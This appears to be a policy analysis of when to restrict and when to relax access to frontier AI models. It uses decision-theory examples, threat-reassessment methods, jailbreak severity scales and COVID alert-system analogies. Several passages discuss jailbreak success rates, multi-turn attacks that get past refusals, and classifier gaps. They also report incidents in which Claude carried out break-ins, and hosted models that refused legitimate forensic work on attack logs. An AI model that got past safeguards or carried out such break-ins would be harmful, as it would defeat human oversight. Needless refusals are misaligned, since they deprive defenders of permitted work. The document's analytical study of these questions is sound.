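| Choice | Threat mild (70%) | Threat severe (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable release now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 − 50 = −30 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
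| Wait, then release only if mild | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Revocable access now, withdrawn if severe | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 14 + 3 = 17 |

Waiting is worth 2 more than irrevocable release, even though it gives up the whole benefit of the first period. This difference is the quasi-option value, which is what the decision-maker gains from being able to wait for more information before choosing. Revocable access is worth far more than either option because people can use the model while the evidence comes in.

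Irrevocable release is better than waiting if a severe threat is unlikely enough. At a 20% chance of a severe threat, release is worth 20 − 10 = 10 and waiting is worth 8. The two are equal at 25%. Release is also better if the damage is small enough. At the original 30% chance, reducing the damage from 50 to 40 makes release worth 8, while waiting is still worth 7.

Waiting is also pointless if the developer learns nothing by it. Releasing in the second period would then have an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5, so a developer that waited would never release, and would end up with 0 instead of the 5 it could have had. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That is only partly true of AI. Testers can attack a model's safeguards before release, but they can't observe how a million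 customers will use it. If the developer can learn about the threat only through use, waiting is worth 0 and revocable access is still worth 17.

The figure of 17 is correct only if withdrawing access prevents all of the 50 in damage. If attackers keep enough from the first period to do 20 of it, revocable access is worth 17 − 6 = 11. If they keep enough to do about 33, it is worth 7, the same as waiting. A developer should therefore ask what attackers would keep after losing access before it relies on being able to revoke it.

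Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. OpenAI tried to get some of the benefit of waiting by releasing GPT-2, an early text-generating model, in stages. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a small version, citing the risk that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published larger versions over the following months, and the largest 264 days after the announcement.

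Each of those publications was irreversible, but OpenAI could observe what people did with a weaker version before publishing a stronger one. In the example, suppose a small version is worth 4 a period and does damage of 10 if the threat proves severe. Releasing it first, and the full model only if the threat is mild, is worth 4 + 7 + 0.3 × (4 − 10) = 9.2. That is better than waiting and much worse than revocable access. This approach also depends on the small version being a good guide to the large one, but a model's most dangerous abilities may appear only at full size.

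A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights can test the full model while it can still be withdrawn. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), quotes a proposal by Anthony Barrett that developers start with hosted or otherwise controlled access and publish weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in this order, but it published the weights eleven days after the hosted service, which is hardly long enough to learn much about misuse.

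Option value is not always large. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than accurate ordinary estimates of the forests' value. Similarly, adding a premium for flexibility won't make up for an AI developer's poor estimate of the threat.

### Closing access, and the ratchet effect

The option-value argument for waiting assumes that the wait can end when the news is good. Legally, restrictions on AI can usually be lifted. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the June ban on Fable 5 with a letter. But restoring access took longer than cutting it off, and was less complete. Around 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back a few days before the public got Fable 5. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos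 5* reports that when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

Some restrictions that can legally be reversed are hard to lift in practice. The best-known explanation is the ratchet effect, the tendency of emergency powers to shrink less after a crisis than they grew during it. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises such as the world wars and the Great Depression enlarged the American government in this way. The effect is measured against how large the government would have been without the crisis. If a government would have grown from 100 to 110 in ordinary times, but instead rises to 160 during a war and falls back to 125, the ratchet has added 15.

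Higgs gives several reasons why governments don't shrink back to their earlier size after a crisis. A crisis creates agencies, whose staff and clients then defend them, and it leaves court rulings that later governments can use. He thinks the most important reason is that a crisis changes what people believe and are used to. Officials get better at running the controls, while people stop getting practice at managing without them. Citizens find that some of the disasters they feared from government control haven't happened, and begin to regard the controls as normal.

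This could plausibly happen with AI, because an office that approves applications for access has a reason to keep approving them, and a firm with approval has an advantage over firms without it. Commey adds that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue and its users' dependence on it, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. The CGO's *Regulatory real options* observes more generally that governments rarely repeal regulations. The standard remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

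The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that emergencies generally work like this. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they respond to civil libertarians who feared a ratchet, in which each emergency leaves the executive with more power than before. They object that the theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise but prevents them from falling, and that it makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to the changes, since those people could foresee that the changes would last. Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and that believers in the ratchet ignore opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights.

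Posner and Vermeule also deny that a lasting change must be a bad one. Another legal scholar, Mark Tushnet (2004), responded to their article in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*. He worried that politicians would exploit the public's errors of judgement in a crisis to get policies they already wanted. Posner and Vermeule (2004) replied in *Emergencies and Political Change* that emergencies had also helped to bring about social security and the emancipation of American slaves. A safeguard introduced in a panic may likewise deserve to stay.

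Posner and Vermeule's complaint about a missing mechanism is too strong as an answer to Higgs, who offers several, but they are right that someone has to show these mechanisms at work in the case at hand. The June controls on Anthropic are weak evidence for a ratchet because they lasted only 18 days, a large company with many customers wanted them gone, and no agency had time to form around them. They did leave behind a stricter classifier, a promise by Anthropic to look for security risks proactively, and a precedent for using export controls against a hosted model. A restriction that lasted for years and benefited the firms inside it would be much more likely to become permanent.

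### What lifting a restriction does not restore

Even a restriction that ends promptly can do permanent damage. A company that rebuilt its product around a competing model while Fable 5 was unavailable would have had little reason to switch back in July. A doctoral student who gives up a project because she can't get access is unlikely to return to it two years later. The NTIA document lists arguments that restrictions on weights could hamper safety research and drive talent and investment to more permissive countries. These are predictions, some from companies that opposed restrictions, and the agency gives no measurements of how much was lost or would come back.

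The loss is clearest where defenders need a model at a particular time. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that they first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. If the team had not had an open-weight model to use, relaxing the hosted models' safeguards a month later would not have helped.

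Lifting a restriction also cannot restore the head start that defenders lost while it was in place. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer withholds a closed model from defenders for six months, attackers may have an open equivalent by the time the defenders get access, and the defenders will have lost the months in which they could have repaired their software first.

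### Is restriction the safe default?

A developer can lift a restriction later but can't take back published weights, which is a good argument against publishing the weights of a model that may be very dangerous. People often make the same argument for restricting access whenever a developer is in doubt, but it is much weaker for a hosted model. The developer can withdraw access to a hosted model too, and limited access may be the only way to gather the evidence needed to decide whether to restrict it.

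The premise that lifting the restriction later will restore what was lost usually fails. In the worked example, waiting is worth 7 only if the restriction is certain to end when the threat proves mild. If there is a 40% chance that it stays in place anyway, waiting is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, less than the 5 from irrevocable release. The break-even point is a chance of about 29%. A permanent loss has the same effect. If customers leave and nobody builds defences during the first period, so that later access is worth 6 instead of 10, waiting is again worth 4.2.

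Environmental economists have studied the same conflict. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) explains that irreversible damage is a reason to act early, while the unrecoverable costs of a policy are a reason to wait. In his basic model, where the whole cost of the policy is unrecoverable, greater uncertainty about future damage raises the level of damage at which a government should act. When both kinds of irreversibility are present, theory alone can't determine which should prevail, though the economist Charles Sims notes that the irreversibility of the policy often has the larger effect. Nobody has shown that this holds for AI, but it shows that caution does not always favour restriction.

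If the potential harm is severe enough, restriction is still justified even when it is hard to lift later. If the damage in the example is 100 instead of 50, irrevocable release is worth 20 − 30 = −10, and keeping the weights private forever is better than publishing them. The break-even point is damage of about 67. A developer that fears a model could help someone start a pandemic can therefore justify restricting it without believing that the restriction will ever be lifted.

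For less extreme threats, the safety of a restriction depends on whether anyone will actually lift it. The person deciding has to receive new evidence, have the authority to act on it, and not fear being stuck with the result. A right to reimpose the restriction quickly, known as snapback, eases that fear, at least for hosted models, because it makes lifting the restriction reversible too.

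## Reassessing the threat: what is measured, by whom and how often

Whoever decides whether to lift a restriction has to judge whether the threat has fallen. This is hard to judge as a whole because a threat level combines at least five factors, and some can rise while others fall in the same month.

| Part of the threat | Change that argues for tightening | Change that argues for relaxing |
|---|---|---|
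| What the model can do | Users discover abilities that testers missed | Tests show that it helps attackers less than the developer feared |
| How well its safeguards hold | Someone finds a broad jailbreak | Skilled attackers try hard to find one and fail |
| What rival tools offer | Rivals restrict their comparable models | A comparable model becomes freely available |
| Who is trying to misuse it | More attempts, or attempts by more skilled groups | Fewer attempts, provided the developer would notice them |
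| How ready the defenders are | Attackers turn to targets nobody has protected | Defenders repair the flaws the model can find |

Suppose people make 2,000 malicious attempts on a model each month. The safeguards let 1% through, 10% of those lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and each attack does $3 million of damage. The expected damage is 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × $3 million, or $6 million a month. A new version then doubles the share of successful attempts that lead to an attack to 20%, while a new classifier halves the share that get through to 0.5%. The expected damage is still $6 million a month, but the developer depends much more on its classifier. If a jailbreak later lets 10% of attempts through, the expected damage will be $120 million a month, twice what it would have been with the old version.

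Developers have the most trouble measuring rival tools. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and regards finding the rest as low-risk. So when a rival model improves, Anthropic can safely let Fable 5 do more, even though Fable 5 itself hasn't changed. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, conceded in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the choice of baseline for such comparisons was still an open question. A model may look dangerous compared with a search engine but harmless compared with the latest open-weight model. If two developers each used the other's model as the baseline, both could relax their restrictions step by step without either appearing to add any risk.

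Evidence about attackers is thin because a developer sees only the attempts it detects on its own model. Dario Amodei wrote, in a reply to a critic reprinted in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. A blocked attempt is evidence for both sides, because it shows that someone is trying and that the safeguard worked. Amodei also wrote, without giving figures, that many companies had secured their systems between February, when Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class, and the general release in June. Measuring defenders' readiness would require counting the serious flaws that remain open and the days users take to install each fix.

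### What a failed attack proves

Testers learn something when their attacks on a safeguard fail, but often less than it seems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so testers who see no successes in n attempts can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about that value. They would need about 300 failed attempts to bound the rate at 1%, and about 30,000 to bound it at 1 in 10,000.

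A filter that stops 99% of attempts offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. The probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 attempts it is 95%.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can make the estimates wrong in either direction. Suppose 1% of jailbreak techniques always work against some classifier and the other 99% never do. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen technique 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not the 63% that independence would imply. But an attacker who finds a working technique can reuse it every time and post it online for others. Testers may likewise learn little more from 300 variations on one idea than from the first. Layers of protection can also fail together. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent,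 but 1 in 100 if both missed the same attacks.

Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the classifier it added to Fable 5 in June covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a new one. Tests that send a single prompt and count refusals can also miss failures, because a model may refuse at first and then help after the user has gradually changed the context. Anthropic called for tests that follow whole conversations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

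The cost of a successful attack is often more informative than a success rate. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four frontier models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in those two models and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't mean there are none. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a jailbreak has got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also points out that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within an attacker's reach, so a strong safeguard on one model gives the public only limited protection.

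Developers also have to repeat the tests for each new version. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted what the models refuse, as Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Two of Anthropic's own checks show that a reassuring result can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that the scan that uncovered Claude's three break-ins missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious. Anthropic also discovered a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months, during which the absence of alarms was poor evidence that nothing was wrong. It then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons,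 though only to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Tests for misalignment look for a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that a clean result on such a test should lower the estimate of risk only if the test would probably have caught the problem. A developer that wants to relax a restriction after clean tests should therefore first plant some known failures and see how many its testers find.

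### A trial with novices

To learn how much harm a safeguard prevents, researchers have to measure what people achieve without it, because tests of the safeguard itself can't show this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

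The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, reaching 21 of the 22 monitored steps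 at a higher rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial had too little statistical power to settle the matter. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. If someone had thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely, a non-significant result should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%, because the trial would have missed a real doubling 64% of the time.

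The trial makes very large effects look unlikely for novices using models from summer 2025, which weakens the case for a restriction based on fear of such effects. It doesn't show that developers were wrong to strengthen their biological safeguards that year as a precaution. It has much less bearing on restrictions meant to stop trained biologists or applied to later models. It also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one process. If the potential harm is a pandemic, even a 1.4-fold increase might justify a restriction. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and recommend that policy adapt to continuing tests in real laboratories.

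Anthropic has since tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with teams that included experts. In the test results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what result would have crossed it, and he doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in advance.

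### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Until recently, developers and governments had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In June 2026, after the government had restricted Fable 5 over one, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google proposed grading each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
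| Breadth | It works for one narrow purpose | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

In the draft that Anthropic published soon afterwards, assessors add up the four scores to get a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessors record CJS-0. Otherwise they may raise the calculated level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

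A jailbreak's rating can fall on reassessment even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating is therefore not much use without a date.

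Adding the scores can also put very different jailbreaks on the same level. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 4. A public trick that anyone can use but that helps only slightly with a few tasks scores 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. A secret, laborious technique that gives experts a broad new ability scores 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. An intelligence service would pay well for the second and ignore the first. Assessors can correct for this by rating the second higher, but then the result depends on their judgement rather than the formula.

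The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its 0-to-3 scale for grading jailbreaks in November 2026 and is taking comments until 21 December. Ferreira (*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. The scale is useful only for jailbreaks that somebody reports, so AI Frontiers urges developers to give outside researchers effective ways to report them. Anthropic opened such a channel for Fable 5 in the summer.

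### Who should judge

Developers do most of the testing, know the most about their models, and earn money when people use them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that assessment in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. This was mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because safeguards or training would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A conclusion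 that rests on limited capability has to be reassessed for each stronger model.

The review's conditions were weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR got much deeper access for its next project, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Although this assessment was better informed than the previous one, outsiders therefore have to take more of it on trust. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, including one unwelcome to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from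 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and METR isn't independent in the sense that the law requires of an accountant. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack the authority of bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared them, because a bank can't remove a supervisor whom its regulator has placed there. But METR's published criticisms are some evidence that its ties to Anthropic haven't silenced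 it.

A government tester could have that authority. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in June 2025. In 2026 CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong, although the failure of the original safeguards had led the same department to restrict the model. Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, but this commitment is voluntary. Whoever does the testing, officials ought to have the results before they impose or lift a restriction, and the testers should be free to publish findings that embarrass their own department.

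### How often

Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The August report covered models up to 15 July. METR's two reviews of it appeared 97 and 113 days after that cutoff, and by mid-November Anthropic had released a newer model.

Whether a review schedule is too slow depends on which part of the threat has changed. NTIA's *Recommendations* on open-weight models uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open-weight one. If that time is four to seven months for hacking, as the UK estimates, all of it could pass between two reviews held six months apart. NTIA recommends that the government choose indicators for each risk that give early warning, and decide in advance which responses to consider. The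 capabilities of closed models are one such indicator, because open models will probably have them later.

Different kinds of evidence need different timetables. Developers should test capabilities and safeguards with every new version, and again whenever someone reports a serious jailbreak. They can watch for misuse continuously and check rival models as they come out. Careful trials with people take far longer. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models were available. If no restriction can be relaxed until such a trial is published, the decision will always rest on evidence about an older model.

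### Public threat levels that stayed up

Governments have long announced threat levels for terrorism, but they have much less experience of lowering them. In March 2002 the United States introduced a five-colour scale that ran from green up through blue, yellow and orange to red. The national level moved between yellow and orange several times but never fell to blue or green before the system ended in 2011. The level for air travel stayed at orange from August 2006 onwards.

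The presidential directive that created the US color-coded terrorism alert scale required officials to consider how credible, specific and grave a threat was, but it didn't set criteria for lowering the level to blue. Officials also risked very little by leaving the level alone, whereas they would have been blamed for lowering it just before an attack. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that cabinet colleagues had pressed to raise the level shortly before the 2004 presidential election. The level didn't change, but the episode shows why people might distrust a scale that politicians control.

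In Britain, intelligence analysts set the terrorism threat level instead of ministers. They raised it to "critical", the highest of five levels, after the Manchester bombing in May 2017 and lowered it four days later. Yet from 2006, when the government began publishing the level, to 2025, it never fell below the middle of the scale. Having independent analysts decide made it easier to lower the level from its highest point, but not to bring it down to the lowest. An alert about one group of bombers can end when the police have caught them, but no comparable event ends general concern about terrorism.

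In 2011 the United States replaced its colour-coded threat levels with alerts about particular threats, each with an end date that the Department of Homeland Security could extend. The department issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a third kind of notice, the bulletin, for general trends without a specific threat. Bulletins also had end dates, and at first the department published a new one whenever the old one was about to expire. The first ran to June 2016, the second to that November and the third to May 2017. For years the end dates mostly determined when officials would rewrite the warning, although one bulletin lapsed in March 2020 and the department issued no other until January 2021. The office that had written the last bulletin also decided whether there should be another.

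## Thresholds for tightening and for relaxing

A developer or government that has measured a threat still has to decide how high the threat must be to justify a restriction, and how far it must fall before the restriction can be lifted.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a restriction loses 2 units of value a week by preventing use, and the threat, if it is real, does 40 units of damage a week while access stays open. The restriction loses 2 units whether or not the threat is real, while the expected loss from staying open is 40 units times the probability that it is real. These are equal at a probability of 2/40, or 5%, so the developer should restrict access whenever it thinks the threat is more than 5% likely to be real. This break-even probability is the loss from the restriction divided by the loss it prevents.

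If the restriction would stop only half the damage, the break-even probability doubles to 10%. With graduated restrictions, the developer compares each step with the one below it. A step that costs 3 more and prevents 10 more in damage is worth taking only if the threat is at least 30% likely.

When the threshold is as low as 5%, weak evidence is enough to tighten. Suppose the developer thinks a threat is 1% likely, then receives a report that is six times as likely to arrive if the threat is real as if it isn't. The probability rises to 5.7%, so the developer should restrict access, even though the report is very probably a false alarm.

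Relaxing a restriction takes much more evidence than tightening it. The threshold is 5% in both directions, but it is so low that a suspicion can justify tightening, while the developer must nearly rule out the threat before relaxing. Suppose a worse report has raised the probability of a real threat to 50%, and the developer has a test that catches a real threat 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. One clean result lowers the probability to 17%, which is still above the threshold. A second, independent one lowers it to 3.8%. If the test catches a real threat only half the time, the developer needs five clean results.

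The answer reverses when restriction is the more harmful error: the developer then needs strong evidence to tighten but only modest evidence to relax. If defenders are using the model to repair a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the restriction might do 30 units of harm a week instead of 2, which raises the break-even probability to 75%. Starting from 80%, a single clean result from the weaker test lowers the probability to 67%, which is below break-even, so the developer should lift the restriction.

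The rule treats each week separately, so it leaves out the value of keeping options open. It also needs accurate inputs. If the damage could be anywhere from 10 to 100, the break-even probability for a restriction costing 2 could be from 20% to 2%. But a developer who uses the rule has to state a probability and two costs, which others can dispute. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises existing AI thresholds because they treat a model as either risky or safe, depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and are hard to update when new evidence arrives.

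### Hysteresis

Measurements fluctuate even when the threat stays the same. Suppose a regulator scores a threat every week and restricts access when the score is above 50. The table compares that rule with one that tightens above 50 but relaxes only below 40.

| Week | Reading | One threshold at 50 | Relax only below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | Open | Open |
| 2 | 52 | Restricted | Restricted |
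| 3 | 49 | Open | Restricted |
| 4 | 53 | Restricted | Restricted |
| 5 | 47 | Open | Restricted |
| 6 | 51 | Restricted | Restricted |
| Number of changes | | 5 | 1 |

Using a different threshold for relaxing than for tightening is called hysteresis. Many thermostats work this way, switching the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't start and stop every minute. The six readings average 50 and all fall within 3 of that average, so the threat may not have changed. With a single threshold, the regulator would have cut users off three times and let them back twice because of noise.

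In this example, hysteresis adds two weeks of restriction, a loss of 4 units at 2 a week, but avoids four changes. It is worth having if each change causes a loss of more than 1 unit, for instance because customers have to move their work to another model and back.

The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the usual noise, but not much wider. With these readings, a rule that relaxed below 47 would also have produced a single change. If the threat later fell to 43 and stayed there, the rule with a threshold of 47 would reopen access, while the rule with a threshold of 40 would keep it closed indefinitely. Where restricting access by mistake does more harm than leaving it open by mistake, the regulator can instead tighten above 60 and relax below 50. Access would then have stayed open for all six weeks.

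### Minimum times, repeated readings and delay

A minimum time at each step also reduces the number of changes. With a single threshold at 50 and a two-week minimum, the regulator would tighten in week 2, relax in week 5 and make no other changes. But it couldn't tighten in week 6, when the reading went back above 50, and it couldn't have done so even if the reading had been 90. A minimum time is therefore safer if it applies only to relaxing.

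Another method is to require several consecutive readings past the threshold. If each reading has a 10% chance of being misleadingly low and the errors are independent, two in a row will mislead only 1% of the time. Each additional reading takes a week. In the first example, waiting a week to tighten against a real threat causes a net harm of 38 (the damage of 40, less the 2 of harm from the restriction), while waiting a week to relax after the threat has gone causes a harm of 2. The developer should therefore tighten after one reading and wait for several before relaxing. When the restriction causes a harm of 30 a week, those delays cause harms of 10 and 30, so the developer should wait for several readings before tightening and relax after one.

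Detection delay is the time it takes for a change in the threat to appear in the readings. If a threat doubles every two weeks and the readings are three weeks old, the true level is about 2.8 times the reading. A regulator who has to keep the true level below 100 must therefore tighten at about 35, which causes more false alarms. When the threat declines, the same delay keeps the restriction in place three weeks longer than necessary.

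### The Austin alert system

Many governments used staged alert systems during the COVID-19 pandemic, but few explained how they chose their thresholds. Researchers who designed such a system for the Austin, Texas, metropolitan area published their method in detail.

Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) described their first version in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*. It had only two settings, lockdown and a relaxed state. A lockdown would begin when the seven-day average of daily hospital admissions rose above a trigger. It would end when the average fell below the same trigger and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the hospitals' surge capacity. The researchers added the second condition to guard against relaxing too early, and it made relaxing harder than tightening, as hysteresis does.

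They calculated that the best trigger was 80 hospital admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that, which they expected to lead to 135 days of lockdown. An arbitrarily chosen trigger of 50 would also have protected the hospitals but would have added more than 150 days of lockdown. They aimed to keep hospitals within capacity with as little lockdown as possible, and minimising deaths would have led to a different answer. They expected nearly 3,000 deaths by September 2021 under the optimised rule, compared with 81 under a continuous lockdown.

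Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) extended the system to four stages (blue, yellow, orange and red) in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures*. Their model divides the population into ten groups by age and risk and simulates how infection spreads among them, with some randomness in each run. Each stage cuts transmission by a fixed share, from 51% in blue to 78% in red. The researchers estimated these reductions from Austin's hospital data.

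They again used the seven-day average of new hospital admissions as the indicator, because confirmed cases rose and fell with the amount of testing, and deaths came several weeks too late to be useful.

They gave a day in blue a cost of 1, a day in yellow 10, in orange 100 and in red 1,000. They then searched for the thresholds that minimized the expected total cost while keeping intensive-care patients within the 331 available beds in at least 95% of 300 simulated epidemics. The resulting thresholds for entering each stage were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. The thresholds for relaxing were the same, so the system had no hysteresis. It relied on the seven-day average and a two-week minimum in each stage to prevent rapid changes.

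Yang and colleagues compared this policy with four others on 300 new simulations:

| Policy | Red stage begins at | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, two stages | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised for all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| Based on France's system | 60% of intensive-care beds occupied | 39 | 38% |
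| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | 25 new cases per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

Austin would have needed more than four times as long in lockdown if it had used only the yellow and red stages. The French rule did badly on both measures, probably because intensive-care beds fill up some time after admissions start to rise, so the strictest stage began too late. The comparison favours the optimised policy because Yang and colleagues tested every policy in their own model and judged it by the goal they had optimised for.

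Austin used the system from May 2020. That October, the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, and the researchers recalculated lower triggers for orange and red. The city entered red on 23 December, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. The city returned to orange on 9 February, after 48 days in red. The October simulations, which assumed 331 beds, had almost never produced more than 16 days in red. The thresholds narrowly protected the hospitals, but the model greatly underestimated how long the restrictions would last.

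By late March 2021, Austin's main county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 across Texas. The lower rate is encouraging, but the county differs from the rest of the state in too many other ways to credit Austin's alert system with the whole gap.

### England's roadmap out of lockdown

England relaxed its COVID-19 restrictions in 2021 with hardly any numerical thresholds. The UK government's *COVID-19 Response* (February 2021) set out four steps and four tests to apply before each one. The tests were that the vaccination programme was continuing successfully, that vaccines were sufficiently reducing hospital admissions and deaths, that infection rates did not risk a surge that would put unsustainable pressure on the health service, and that new variants had not fundamentally changed the government's assessment of the risks.

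The plan also required at least five weeks between steps. The government expected the effects of each step to take about four weeks to show up in the data, and promised a week's notice before the next step. Each step had an earliest possible date.

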